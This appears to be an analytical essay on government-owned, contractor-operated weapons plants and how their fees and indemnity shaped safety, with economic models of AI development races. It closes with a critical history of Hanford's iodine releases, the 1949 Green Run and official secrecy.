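# Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated Programs and Indemnity: Weapons Plants as a Model for a National AI Program

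## What a government-owned, contractor-operated plant is

A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant is a factory or laboratory that the state owns and a private firm or university runs under contract. The state owns the land, buildings, machinery and product, while the contractor supplies the managers and employs the workers. The state reimburses the contractor's costs and usually pays a fee on top. The United States has made its nuclear warheads and much of its conventional ammunition in GOCO plants since the 1940s. The nuclear plants belonged first to the Army, then to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that Congress created in 1946. The Energy Department has owned them since 1977.

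### Who owns, works, decides and pays

The U.S. Code's *Production facilities* section makes the Atomic Energy Commission the exclusive owner of facilities that make plutonium and enriched uranium. The exceptions are research installations too small to produce enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time, plants licensed by the Commission, and plants owned by an enrichment corporation created later.

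The government also owns what the contractor buys. The U.S. Supreme Court described the terms in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), a case about New Mexico's power to tax three companies working at the federal atomic laboratories there. One of them, Sandia Corporation, managed an entire laboratory. When it bought equipment, title passed directly from the seller to the federal government, which also bore the risk of loss. Sandia itself owned only $1,000 in US bonds.

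The workers, by contrast, are on the contractor's payroll. In *Powell v. United States Cartridge Co* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that people working for a private operator at a government munitions plant were not federal employees under the national labor standards law. The contractor hires and supervises them, but they tend to stay at the site when a new operator takes over, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* (2025). The guide says the department's operating contractors employ about 100,000 people, compared with about 14,000 federal employees.

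Ramey, then a member of the Commission, wrote in *Economy in Government Contracting* (about 1964) that the agency was responsible for "what" the plants did and the contractor for "how". In practice the agency set the program, the production goals and the budget ceilings, while the contractor managed the work. The agency also controlled some of the "how". It approved most subcontracts above $10,000 and salaries above $25,000, and it kept field offices at the sites, with staff who matched the contractor's managers post for post. The law also says every production contract must require the operator to file reports, admit inspectors and obey the agency's safety and security rules, so the same agency sets both the output and the safety rules.

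The money comes almost directly from the Treasury. Under the system the Supreme Court described, the government, the contractor and a bank set up a special account, and the contractor drew on it to pay its staff and suppliers. Federal funds covered each draft, so the contractor did not have to spend its own money and wait for repayment. If the government failed to supply the funds, the contractor no longer had to perform the work.

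Despite this, the Court held unanimously that the three companies were separate from the government and had to pay New Mexico's taxes. The companies ordered goods in their own names and did not need federal approval for each purchase. The justices called the Energy Department's agreements "a unique species of contract" and found that the usual legal terms of principal and agent could not describe them.

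### How it differs from an arsenal and from a supplier

The older American practice was the arsenal, a weapons plant with government employees at every level. Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia, for example, made ammunition for the Army. The agency that wants the output of such a plant employs the people who produce it, so there is no contract between them and nobody earns a fee. The government still runs some facilities this way. According to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the Energy Department's own employees do the work at one of 17 national laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. Contractors manage the other 16.

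An ordinary supplier owns its factory and sells its output. If it sells at a firm fixed price, it keeps any savings and pays for any overrun. It can also look for other customers, whereas the operator of a government nuclear site may generally take only the work that its contract with the Energy Department allows. Ramey compared the relationship under the Commission's contracts to that between a home office and a branch office, and contrasted it with the relationship between buyer and seller in the Defense Department's weapons purchases.

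A contractor can operate the same plant for a long time. GAO's *Army Contracting Practices for Conventional Ammunition at Its Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated Plants* (1984) reports that the Army usually held a competition for the first contract at a plant and then renewed it without one. The Army reopened the bidding when it was unhappy with the operator's cost or performance, when the two sides could not agree on terms, or when the operator wanted to leave. Three decades later, GAO found that about half of the Energy Department's spending on operating contracts went to contractors that had won without competition or had made the only offer.

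### Why the state chose it in the 1940s

The arsenals were too small for a world war. The Joint Munitions Command's *History of the Ammunition Industrial Base* (2010), an Army account, explains that in peacetime the arsenals were meant to preserve skills and supply modest quantities, with private industry filling the gap in wartime. After 1918 that reserve largely disappeared as the peace movement branded arms makers "merchants of death", commercial firms abandoned munitions, and the government sold most of the plants it had built. When rearmament began in 1940, the Army had too few factories of its own, and private industry was not ready to make up the shortfall.

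Government ownership solved the problem of capital. A company had little reason to invest in a cartridge factory that might stand idle after the war, but it could provide managers for one that the government paid for. *United States v. United States Cartridge Co.*, a later court case, records the terms of one such contract. In December 1940, the government hired a firm to operate the St. Louis Ordnance Plant, which did not yet exist, and agreed to cover the firm's costs and pay it a fixed fee. The firm's early duties included training the plant's future workers.

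By the Department of Energy's account, the federal government also lacked the physicists to design an atomic bomb and the engineers to manufacture one. The Army's Manhattan Engineer District therefore managed the project and drew its science from universities and its engineering from industry. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. The District had spent about $2.2 billion on plants, whole towns and university research by the end of the war, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

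Secrecy helps explain why the government wanted to own the sites, fence them and control who entered. It cannot explain why the government wanted contractors, because spreading the work among many companies made secrets harder to keep. Congress also addressed secrecy in the atomic energy law, which lets the agency award production contracts without public advertising if it certifies that defense and security require this. After the war, the Senate committee that drafted the 1946 act kept the contractors because it wanted to combine a government monopoly on bomb material with the skill of American industry.

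The Energy Department gave these agreements their present name, the management and operating contract, in 1983. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *17.601 Definition* defines the term as an agreement to run or support a research, production or testing site on the government's behalf, where the site mainly serves an agency's major programs. Other agencies may use such contracts if they have the legal authority, but only the Energy Department has done so.

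By the end of the Cold War, GOCO sites were common across the American military. GAO (1989) counted 41 contractor-operated sites owned by the Defense Department and 26 owned by the Energy Department as of March that year. Of the Defense sites, the Army owned 24, the Air Force 11 and the Navy 6. These figures cover only sites that treated, stored or disposed of hazardous waste, so they are a minimum. Many of the sites were very large, including an explosives plant that covered 13,800 acres. The Energy Department has since reduced its number of operating contracts, but it still spent almost $19 billion on 22 of them in fiscal year 2015, nearly three-quarters of its total spending.

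### Costs, fees and indemnity

Most of these plants run on cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the agency pays the contractor's allowable costs, whatever they turn out to be. Agencies use these contracts when nobody can specify the work closely enough or estimate its price in advance. The agency usually also pays a fee, which is the contractor's profit.

The parties set a fixed fee at the outset, and it does not change with the actual cost of the work. An award fee depends on the agency's judgment of how well the contractor has performed against criteria in the contract. In GAO's 1989 count, 10 Defense contractors and 14 Energy contractors worked for award fees. GAO's *Performance Evaluations Could Better Assess Management and Operating Contractor Costs* (2019) found that the Energy Department generally gave its operators high ratings and paid out more than 90% of the available performance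 incentives.

Suppose that an operator expects to spend $100 million in a year on running a plant, and that costs then climb to $120 million, all of them allowable. Its profit depends on the type of contract:

| Type of contract | Profit if costs are $100 million | Profit if costs are $120 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $105 million | $5 million | Loss of $15 million |
| Costs plus a fixed fee of $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
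| Costs plus an award fee of up to $5 million, with 80% awarded | $4 million | $4 million |
| Costs plus 5% of costs | $5 million | $6 million |

The state pays all of the extra $20 million under both the fixed fee and the award fee. With an award fee, an agency that cares about the overrun may mark the operator down for it. Under the contract in the last row, the operator earns more by spending more. The government used contracts of this type in the First World War and later abolished them, according to *Acquisition in World War II*. In atomic energy law, the U.S. Code's *Contract practices* section separately bars the Commission from using the "cost-plus-percentage-of-cost system". The agency may still consider the size of the job when it sets a fee in advance, but the fee cannot then grow with the bills.

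Reimbursement covers the expense of running the plant, but claims from outsiders are a separate matter. In the New Mexico case, the government disclaimed responsibility for wrongful injuries that the contractors' employees might cause. This left the companies exposed to lawsuits unless they had indemnity, which is a promise by one party to pay another's legal liability to third parties. If the plant in the example contaminated nearby farms and a court awarded the farmers $200 million, an operator without indemnity would owe 40 years' worth of its fixed fee. With full indemnity, the government would pay the farmers and the operator would keep its $5 million annual fee. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main source of indemnity for nuclear accidents. The Energy Department's protection went further in the 1980s, shielding its contractors from "virtually all financial risks and liabilities"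 because it considered their work uniquely technical and hazardous, according to a 1989 GAO report.

### Racing, and two open questions

Racing means putting speed before safety because a rival may get there first. The American bomb program began in fear of a rival. A Department of Energy history recounts that Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, physicists who had fled Europe, felt they had to warn in 1939 that German scientists might build the bomb first. After the war, the Soviet Union became the rival. The Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History* notes that Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads, began production in April 1952, a year after the Commission chose the site. It adds that the urgency of the arms race made weapons production and testing a national priority, despite the danger from the materials. This haste alone does not count as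 racing unless someone gave up safety to save time.

A GOCO plant is owned by a state that may be racing a rival and can keep its work secret, and run by a firm that works for a fee and bears little of the loss if something goes wrong. It is unclear whether this makes the plant less safe than one run by civil servants, or one that a private company owns and must answer for. Ramey thought a fixed fee helped, because an operator that gained nothing by cutting costs had no reason to skimp on safety. GAO, looking at hazardous waste in 1989, worried that operators who never paid for their violations would have less reason to avoid them.

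The other question is whether the terms on which the state ran its weapons plants would suit a national AI project carried out by contractors. Such a project would be a state-directed program to build the most advanced AI. Some proposals would have frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, do the work under government contract. These labs hold much of the necessary skill, as DuPont and the universities did in 1942.

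## How fees and indemnity change a contractor's reasons to be safe

The safety of a GOCO plant depends partly on who gains and who loses when the plant stops work to fix a hazard. A critic can argue that such a plant combines the worst of both state and private control. The argument has three premises:

1. The contractor bears neither the cost of running the plant nor the damage from an accident.
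2. The contractor's fee rises with output, so a delay for the sake of safety costs it money.
3. The state does bear the costs, but secrecy, legal immunity and urgency weaken its reasons to insist on safety.

Under these conditions, nobody with power over the plant gains by slowing down. The owner of a private factory must pay for at least part of the harm it does, and the civil servants who run an arsenal earn no fee for its output. A GOCO contractor is under neither restraint, so on this argument its plant will be less safe than a private factory or an arsenal.

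GAO's 1989 findings on hazardous waste give the premises some support. Under Energy Department rules, officials were to tie award fees to a contractor's output, although they could also consider safety and security. The Justice Department held that one federal agency could not sue or fine another. Four of the six courts to consider the question had ruled that states could not fine federal agencies under the hazardous waste law. Regulators could still fine the contractors, but the Energy Department's policy was to pay those fines itself.

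Suppose that a plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost the public $2 billion. A $10 million upgrade would cut the chance to 1% for one year. It would prevent $20 million of expected harm (1% of $2 billion), twice its price, so the public should want it. But installing it would interrupt production, and a contractor whose fee depends on output would lose $1 million.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

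The first case is an ordinary firm that owns the plant, sells its output at a fixed price and has $500 million in assets. An accident would ruin the firm, but it can lose no more than those assets, so the upgrade is worth 1% of $500 million to it, or $5 million. That is less than the $10 million price, so the firm declines even without counting any lost production.

Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages it may cause. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters it only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of harm. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses a level of care, *x*, which determines the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident with loss *L*. The best level of care for society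 minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. A firm whose assets are smaller than *L* counts only the part of the loss it could pay, so it generally takes too little care. If its assets are small enough, it takes none.

Shavell proved that firms with limited assets have a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule than under strict liability. The firm in the example faces strict liability, under which it pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if it had failed to take due care. If a court would accept the upgrade as due care, installing it would free the firm from all liability and save it 2% of $500 million, or $10 million, so the firm would break even.

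Private ownership is thus a weak benchmark when the possible harm is very large. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) makes this point about AI companies, none of which could pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

An indemnified contractor would also decline the upgrade, but for a different reason. The state pays for the upgrade and would pay for the accident, so the contractor spends nothing and gains nothing from the lower risk, but it still loses $1 million in fee. If the upgrade lasted three years, the ordinary firm would gain about $15 million and would install it. The contractor would still decline, because it gains nothing however long the upgrade lasts.

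Indemnity resembles liability insurance that covers the whole loss. Shavell showed that when the law compels firms to buy such cover, they take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe it and charge careless firms more, but take none if the insurer cannot observe it. The second outcome is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again concluded that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot.

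A contractor with free indemnity pays no premium, so even a state that monitors it closely cannot charge it more for carelessness, as an insurer would. The state can adjust the fee instead. If the agency offers $2 million for installing the upgrade, the contractor comes out $1 million ahead and installs it. The state then spends $12 million in all to prevent $20 million of expected harm.

A contractor may have other things to lose. Suppose it would lose the contract after an accident, and with it ten more years of a $5 million fee. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $500,000 to the contractor, half of what it loses through the delay. A company that also stood to lose $100 million of commercial business would gain $1.5 million in total from the lower risk, and would install the upgrade without any safety fee. A large manufacturer with a reputation to protect may therefore behave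 differently from a company that exists only to run one site, even under an identical contract. Managers may also fear prison, and Shavell counted criminal penalties among the possible remedies for firms that cannot pay.

Indemnity lets victims collect from a state that is able to pay, which is one clear advantage over leaving a small firm to face its own lawsuits. Shavell noted that extending liability to another party can reduce risk if that party has assets at stake and can control the firm's conduct. A state that owns the plant, writes the contract and expects to pay the full $2 billion fits this description. It has a $20 million incentive to order the upgrade, four times the ordinary firm's.

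### Measured output and unmeasured care

An agency can count the bomb parts a plant operator finishes, but it has more trouble judging whether supervisors train people well or report near misses frankly. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay someone when some duties are easier to measure than others. Their main illustration was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

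In their model, a worker divides a limited amount of attention among several tasks, so a higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. If a task is essential and nobody can measure it, the best contract may pay a fixed sum and offer no reward for measured results, even if the worker has no fear of risk. This result assumes that people will do some work without extra pay and are willing to divide that work among tasks as the employer wishes.

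The case for paying a fixed sum is stronger when the employer owns the equipment and cannot easily measure changes in its value, because a bonus for output then tempts the worker to neglect maintenance. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed to hamburger chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales but managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. A GOCO operator is like the manager of a company-owned restaurant, because the government owns the plant.

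These results reverse part of the "worst of both" argument. They suggest that cost reimbursement with a fixed fee can protect quality, much as Ramey had argued from experience. In the example, a contractor with a fixed fee loses nothing from the delay and gains nothing from the upgrade, so it has no financial reason to object if the agency tells it to make the upgrade. The harm comes from adding a reward for output to a contract that shields the operator from losses. The award fees at Rocky Flats are the main test of this among the cases.

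A safety fee can also create bad incentives. A $2 million payment for new equipment, which an inspector can see, may draw managers away from training, which the inspector cannot see. If the fee depends on the number of accidents reported, the contractor can earn it by leaving some out of its reports. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave students test answers in 1989 to improve her own rating.

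They suggest other ways to protect the unmeasured work. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to someone else. It can also restrict what people may do instead of paying them to do something better. At a weapons plant, this could mean a safety staff with no stake in production and a rule that work stops until the staff has finished its checks.

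### Cutting costs when nobody can write down quality

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should provide a service itself rather than hire a firm. In their model, a manager can look for ways to raise quality and for ways to cut costs, but cutting costs also lowers quality. The contract is too vague to cover either kind of change.

A private contractor keeps the money it saves and ignores the damage to quality, so it cuts costs too far. It also does too little to improve quality, because it must bargain with the government over payment and gets only half the benefit. A public employee needs the government's permission for any change and receives a smaller share of the gain, so they do too little to cut costs or improve quality. Government provision is better when cost-cutting badly damages quality and either quality improvements matter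 little or employees have nearly as much reason as contractors to make them.

Hart and his co-authors applied the model to prisons, where contracts can specify meals in detail but guard quality only loosely. Over 15 months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have recorded injuries differently, so this evidence is weak. There is more detail about a New Jersey detention center for immigrants, whose private operator had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded warehouse goods and gave them too little training. During a riot in 1995, the guards ran away.

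The three economists thought that private firms should generally supply weapons, because the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform and innovation is so valuable. That reasoning applies much less to the factory than to the weapon. A warhead part can meet every specification while the plant that made it contaminates the surrounding area. Plant safety is more like the training of prison guards, because it depends on daily conduct that a contract cannot fully describe.

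The model also leaves out cost reimbursement, a central feature of the GOCO plant. It assumes that the government and the contractor share no costs, and that the contractor is tempted to cut corners because it keeps what it saves. Suppose the upgrade is due for renewal. A firm working at a fixed price would save $10 million by skipping it and add only $5 million to its expected liability. If the contractor were on cost reimbursement, the Treasury would keep the whole $10 million, so any temptation to skip the upgrade would have to come from the fee.

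The table shows the choices for one year, in millions of dollars, and leaves out the contractor's reputation and its hope of keeping the contract.

| Who decides, and on what terms | Cost of upgrade | Value of lower risk | Change in fee | Net gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm with $500 million in assets | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 | Decline |
| Indemnified contractor with an output fee | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Decline |
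| Indemnified contractor with a fixed fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do as the agency asks |
| Indemnified contractor with an output fee and a $2 million safety fee | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | Install |
| State that will pay for all the harm | 10 | 20 | 0 | +10 | Install |

Reimbursement removes the contractor's motive to cut safety spending, but also its motive to spend on safety. The contractor then responds to its fee and the instructions it receives. The government controls both, so the "worst of both" argument depends heavily on the government's priorities.

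Those priorities can easily go wrong. If secrecy and immunity let victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the upgrade saves the state $5 million, and the state has no more financial reason to buy it than the ordinary firm had. A state that expects to compensate victims in full may still decline the upgrade if it is in a hurry. If officials value the lost production time at $15 million, they will put the upgrade's total cost at $25 million, against savings of $20 million. An agency may also fail to enforce its contract, as the immigration service did in New Jersey even where the operator had plainly broken it.

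### When the customer is racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model of why teams racing to build the first powerful AI give up safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

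Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*. More teams and greater enmity both make disaster more likely.

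The model contains no contractors, but it can show roughly what might change if rival firms went to work for one state. Let μ be 1, and suppose that three American labs and one foreign lab are racing with an enmity of 0.5. The risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 4), or 50%. The United States then hires its three labs and runs them as a single team against the foreign one:

- If enmity stays at 0.5, the risk falls to zero.
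- If enmity rises to 1, because governments fear each other more than companies do, the risk is 50%, the same as before.
- If enmity rises to 1 and the state keeps its three contractors racing each other for the next contract, there are still four teams and the risk is 75%.

Hiring the labs therefore helps only if the state ends the competition among them without replacing it with fiercer competition against rivals abroad. The calculation is crude because it uses the same level of enmity between every pair of teams.

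Keeping secrets from a rival may reduce the danger, although keeping them from courts and inspectors weakens the state's reasons to be careful. In the two-team race with an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know exactly how capable each of them is, because a team with a narrow lead then takes more risks to keep it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. In one illustrative scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If three labs instead follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, the probability falls from 75% to 6%, and the most dangerous period of development lasts 69 months instead of 18. A state that was the single customer of all three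 labs could write such a rule into their contracts.

Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but a state with a rival close behind might not accept four years of delay. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%. These figures rest on assumptions about a hypothetical scenario and are not forecasts, but they show how much of the benefit depends on how long the customer will wait.

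Two sources give reason to doubt that patience. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. It adds that regulation can sometimes stop a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is harder between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may be reluctant to slow down for safety if they believe others are not doing the same.

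Still, a race between two sides is not always inevitable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers that can change speed at any time. When the danger is moderate, both racing and careful pacing are stable outcomes, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research makes pacing more likely.

Indemnity can encourage contractors in a race to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game between two players who each always play safe or always play unsafe. Unsafe players run some risk of a setback that wipes out their payoff. If that risk is below about 51%, the only stable outcome is that both play unsafe. Above about 92%, the only stable outcome is that both play safe, and in between either outcome is stable. A sponsor's promise to cover the loss would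 have the same effect as lowering the risk, so it could make a careful contractor careless. This effect should be strongest for accidents that the contractor would survive, because no sponsor could compensate for a catastrophe that destroyed the firm and its staff.

### Predictions for the cases

Accident counts alone cannot settle the matter, because governments gave contractors some of their most dangerous work. The models do yield more specific predictions:

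1. Contractors should cut corners where their fees depend on production, and should change their behavior soon after the agency moves money from output to safety, even if the indemnity stays the same. Operators with a fixed fee or none should do better. If their record is just as poor, the fee is probably not the cause.
2. Spending on safety should follow the agency's priorities. Cases in which the contractor asked for safety money and the agency refused would show that the customer decides. If contractors hid hazards that the agency wanted to fix and was ready to pay for, more of the blame would belong to them.
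3. Safety at the same plant, under the same type of contract, should get worse when the state is in a hurry and improve when demand falls or outside inspectors gain access. Bad practice that continued unchanged after the hurry had passed would count against urgency as the explanation.
4. Contractors that pay their own fines should break fewer rules. Unlike the Energy Department, the Defense Department generally made its contractors pay for hazardous waste violations in the 1980s, so the two groups offer a comparison. Similar rates of violation would suggest that liability matters less than the argument supposes.
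5. Large companies with commercial reputations to protect should be more careful than companies formed to run a single site.
6. GOCO plants should be less safe than plants where civil servants did similar work under the same secrecy and pressure. If the government's own plants did equally badly, the plants were unsafe but the contractors did not make them so, and the "worst of both" argument fails. If the government's plants did worse, hiring contractors made the work safer.

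## DuPont and General Electric at Hanford and Savannah River, 1942–1989

DuPont built and operated the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State for a fee of one dollar. General Electric took over the site in 1946 and also agreed to make no profit. DuPont later charged a dollar a year to run the Savannah River Plant in South Carolina, which made plutonium and tritium for warheads. Neither company could earn more by working faster, and both had commercial reputations to protect. If rewards for output make contractors careless, these plants should have been relatively safe.

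### A contract for one dollar

DuPont did not want to build Hanford. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, wanted the company because it had made explosives since 1802 and designed its own factories, but nobody there had worked with radioactivity. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, an Energy Department history, executives told Groves in November 1942 that regular production might begin in 1945 if every favorable assumption held, and that the odds were poor. Groves had already told them that the outcome of the war might depend on their answer, and in December they accepted.

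The contract covered DuPont's costs and added a fixed fee of one dollar. The company gave up any patents arising from the work, and the government promised to cover its losses and liabilities. DuPont refused a profit because critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, and its leaders feared new accusations of war profiteering. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, said that DuPont would leave the atomic weapons business when the war ended.

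Nobody could have set a sensible fixed price for Hanford. The B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reproduces a statement agreed between the government, DuPont and the University of Chicago, whose scientists had developed the process. By September 1943, American laboratories had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the plant was supposed to make about a pound a day. DuPont offered its cost figures as rough estimates only. It understood that the government cared more about speed, reliable production and safe operation than about cost.

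The same document gives DuPont's case for indemnity. Some hazards could not be measured, and others might be unforeseen. Since DuPont had taken the work only because of the war, its resources "cannot justly be placed in jeopardy". The company promised to work as safely as its judgment allowed but refused responsibility for the results, including those of its own employees' mistakes. The government accepted that responsibility, 14 years before the Price-Anderson Act. The indemnity followed from the fee, since one dollar left DuPont no profit to cover the risk of a disaster.

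DuPont also insisted on complete control of the project, which reduced the Chicago scientists to a supporting role. But the university still had to review and agree to each major technical decision before DuPont acted on it.

### Precautions and shortcuts

A Hanford reactor, or pile, was a block of graphite 36 feet high. Aluminum tubes through the block held uranium cylinders, and river water flowed past the cylinders to cool them. In the 1943 memorandum, the parties described what might happen if the water stopped and the control rods failed. The water would begin to boil within three seconds. As steam pushed the remaining water out of the tubes, the chain reaction could speed up until the uranium burned or exploded, spreading a radioactive cloud that would kill or injure people in its path.

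DuPont planned several layers of protection. Safety rods would enter the pile automatically within 1.5 seconds. Two sets of pumps would run on independent sources of power, with emergency reservoirs as backup. The piles would stand six to seven miles apart, and the siting rules allowed no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area. The parties admitted that this isolation slowed the work and greatly increased its cost.

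DuPont's engineers also wanted spare capacity in the piles, because by-products of the reaction might "poison" a pile by absorbing neutrons, and it would then need extra reactivity to keep running. They added about 500 tubes to the roughly 1,500 in the 1943 design, although some of the Chicago physicists thought the additional tubes unnecessary. When the first pile started up in September 1944, a by-product called xenon did shut it down, and the operators brought it to full power by loading uranium into the extra tubes. The added tubes helped the production schedule more than they protected people living nearby, but the decision to include them shows how little DuPont trusted untested calculations.

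In other respects the project gave up safety for speed. DuPont would normally have gone from the laboratory to a pilot plant and then to a first full-size unit. At Hanford it knowingly departed from this sequence and designed the full-size plant while it was still building a small trial version, because the government believed that enemy scientists were working toward the same weapon.

Secrecy also prevented a practice evacuation. DuPont proposed one to prepare for an emergency, and Groves refused because it "would cause a complete breakdown in the security of the project". The exchange appears in the *ACHRE Report* of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate government radiation experiments and deliberate releases of radiation.

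DuPont and the government mostly put off dealing with the plant's waste. The liquid left over from extracting plutonium was too radioactive to pour into the river or the ground, so they planned to store it indefinitely, adding 25 million gallons for each year of full operation. It contained valuable uranium, but they decided that developing a way to recover it would take too much effort away from making plutonium. The plant held its cooling water in basins before returning it to the Columbia River. Calculations suggested that this was safe, and experiments to confirm it were still under way.

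### Iodine and the cooling time

The gases were a more immediate danger to people living nearby. When workers dissolved the used uranium in acid, it gave off iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. Half of the remaining iodine decays every eight days, so the simplest protection is to let the uranium cool for longer before dissolving it. A quarter of the iodine is left after 16 days, and about one part in 2,400 after 90 days.

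Longer cooling also delayed plutonium production. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation* (2008), a ruling in the lawsuits that followed, notes that longer cooling often conflicted with federal orders to raise production. The Chicago scientists had set a limit on the dose to the thyroid and approved procedures that they believed would keep exposure within it. They did not know that most of the exposure would come through milk from cows grazing on contaminated pasture.

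Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947, according to the Advisory Committee. A later federal study estimated that 88% of the site's iodine emissions came in 1944–1946. DuPont, which earned one dollar as the contractor, was in charge for most of that period.

DuPont left Hanford as planned, despite a plea from the secretary of war, and General Electric replaced it on September 1, 1946. General Electric asked for longer cooling times to reduce releases of radioactive iodine. The Atomic Energy Commission, which became its customer in 1947, refused, and the company kept producing at the pace the government wanted. This is strong evidence that the customer decided how safely the plant would operate.

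The Commission soon became more cautious. Its safety review panel concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". By 1949, fuel commonly cooled for 90 to 100 days, scrubbers removed about 90% of the remaining iodine, and daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. General Electric worked without profit both before and after this change, so the fee cannot explain it. Better equipment, a better understanding of the danger and the end of the wartime rush all contributed.

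### The Green Run

In December 1949, the plant deliberately reversed these precautions for one experiment. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and the Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium plants by detecting the gases they gave off. Earlier test flights had picked up Hanford's emissions no more than two miles away, because the site had become so much cleaner. The military wanted a much larger release, and representatives of the civilian Commission and General Electric agreed to it when they met with the Air Force at Hanford on October 25.

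Early on December 3, workers dissolved "green" fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, which gave the experiment its name, the Green Run. Such fuel contains about 600 times as much iodine-131 as it would after 90 days. The workers also left the scrubbers off. About 8,000 curies of iodine went up the stack. This was almost certainly Hanford's largest single-day release, though only about 1% of the total released during the peak years.

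Jack Healy, who worked in the Hanford division responsible for radiation safety, gave the final approval for the release on the evening of December 2, although the weather had not turned out as planned. Some people later suspected that the Air Force had pressed for it, but Healy remembered no pressure. The plume hung over the area for several days. Contamination on vegetation reached as much as 400 times the permanent limit that experts had set to protect livestock.

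Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, reported that the risk to personnel had been "negligible". He added that the safety divisions would resist a repetition, because the contamination had come close to significant levels and had not spread as predicted. Their objection came too late to prevent the experiment. Economic theory suggests giving responsibility for safety to people with no stake in production. Healy's division normally met that condition, but its staff were helping to run this experiment and take the measurements, so they had an interest in going ahead.

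The planners knew what was happening, and many workers helped monitor the air, plants and animals. People downwind received no warning and learned of the release only in 1986. The Advisory Committee thought its effects on public health were quite limited. It also found little sign that the experiment had been useful. The Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it.

### Hiding risks to avoid liability

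The Green Run had an intelligence purpose that could justify some secrecy. But the Advisory Committee found that in 1947 the Commission kept wartime experiments on people secret because it feared "adverse effects on public opinion" and possible lawsuits, even where it did not invoke national security. Officials gave these reasons privately while saying publicly that only national security could justify secrecy.

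Dan Guttman, the Committee's executive director, later stated the finding more broadly. In *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (2002), he wrote that the Commission and its contractors had a policy of hiding risks to avoid liability and embarrassment, and that this policy extended to weapons workers and their communities. Goodman, who studied deliberate releases for the Committee, wrote that the Commission's insurance branch gained a formal role in deciding which documents to declassify, in order to shield the agency and its officials from legal claims.

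The documents on human experiments are the clearest evidence of this motive. Hanford officials tended to mix concern about publicity with concern about security. In 1946, two security agents took Karl Herde, a biologist who had worked for DuPont, to visit local farms. They introduced him as a Department of Agriculture specialist so that he could hold a radiation detector over the animals' thyroids while their owners looked elsewhere. Herde later recalled that news of iodine across the region would have had a "tremendous public relations impact", and that other radioactive traces might have had military significance.

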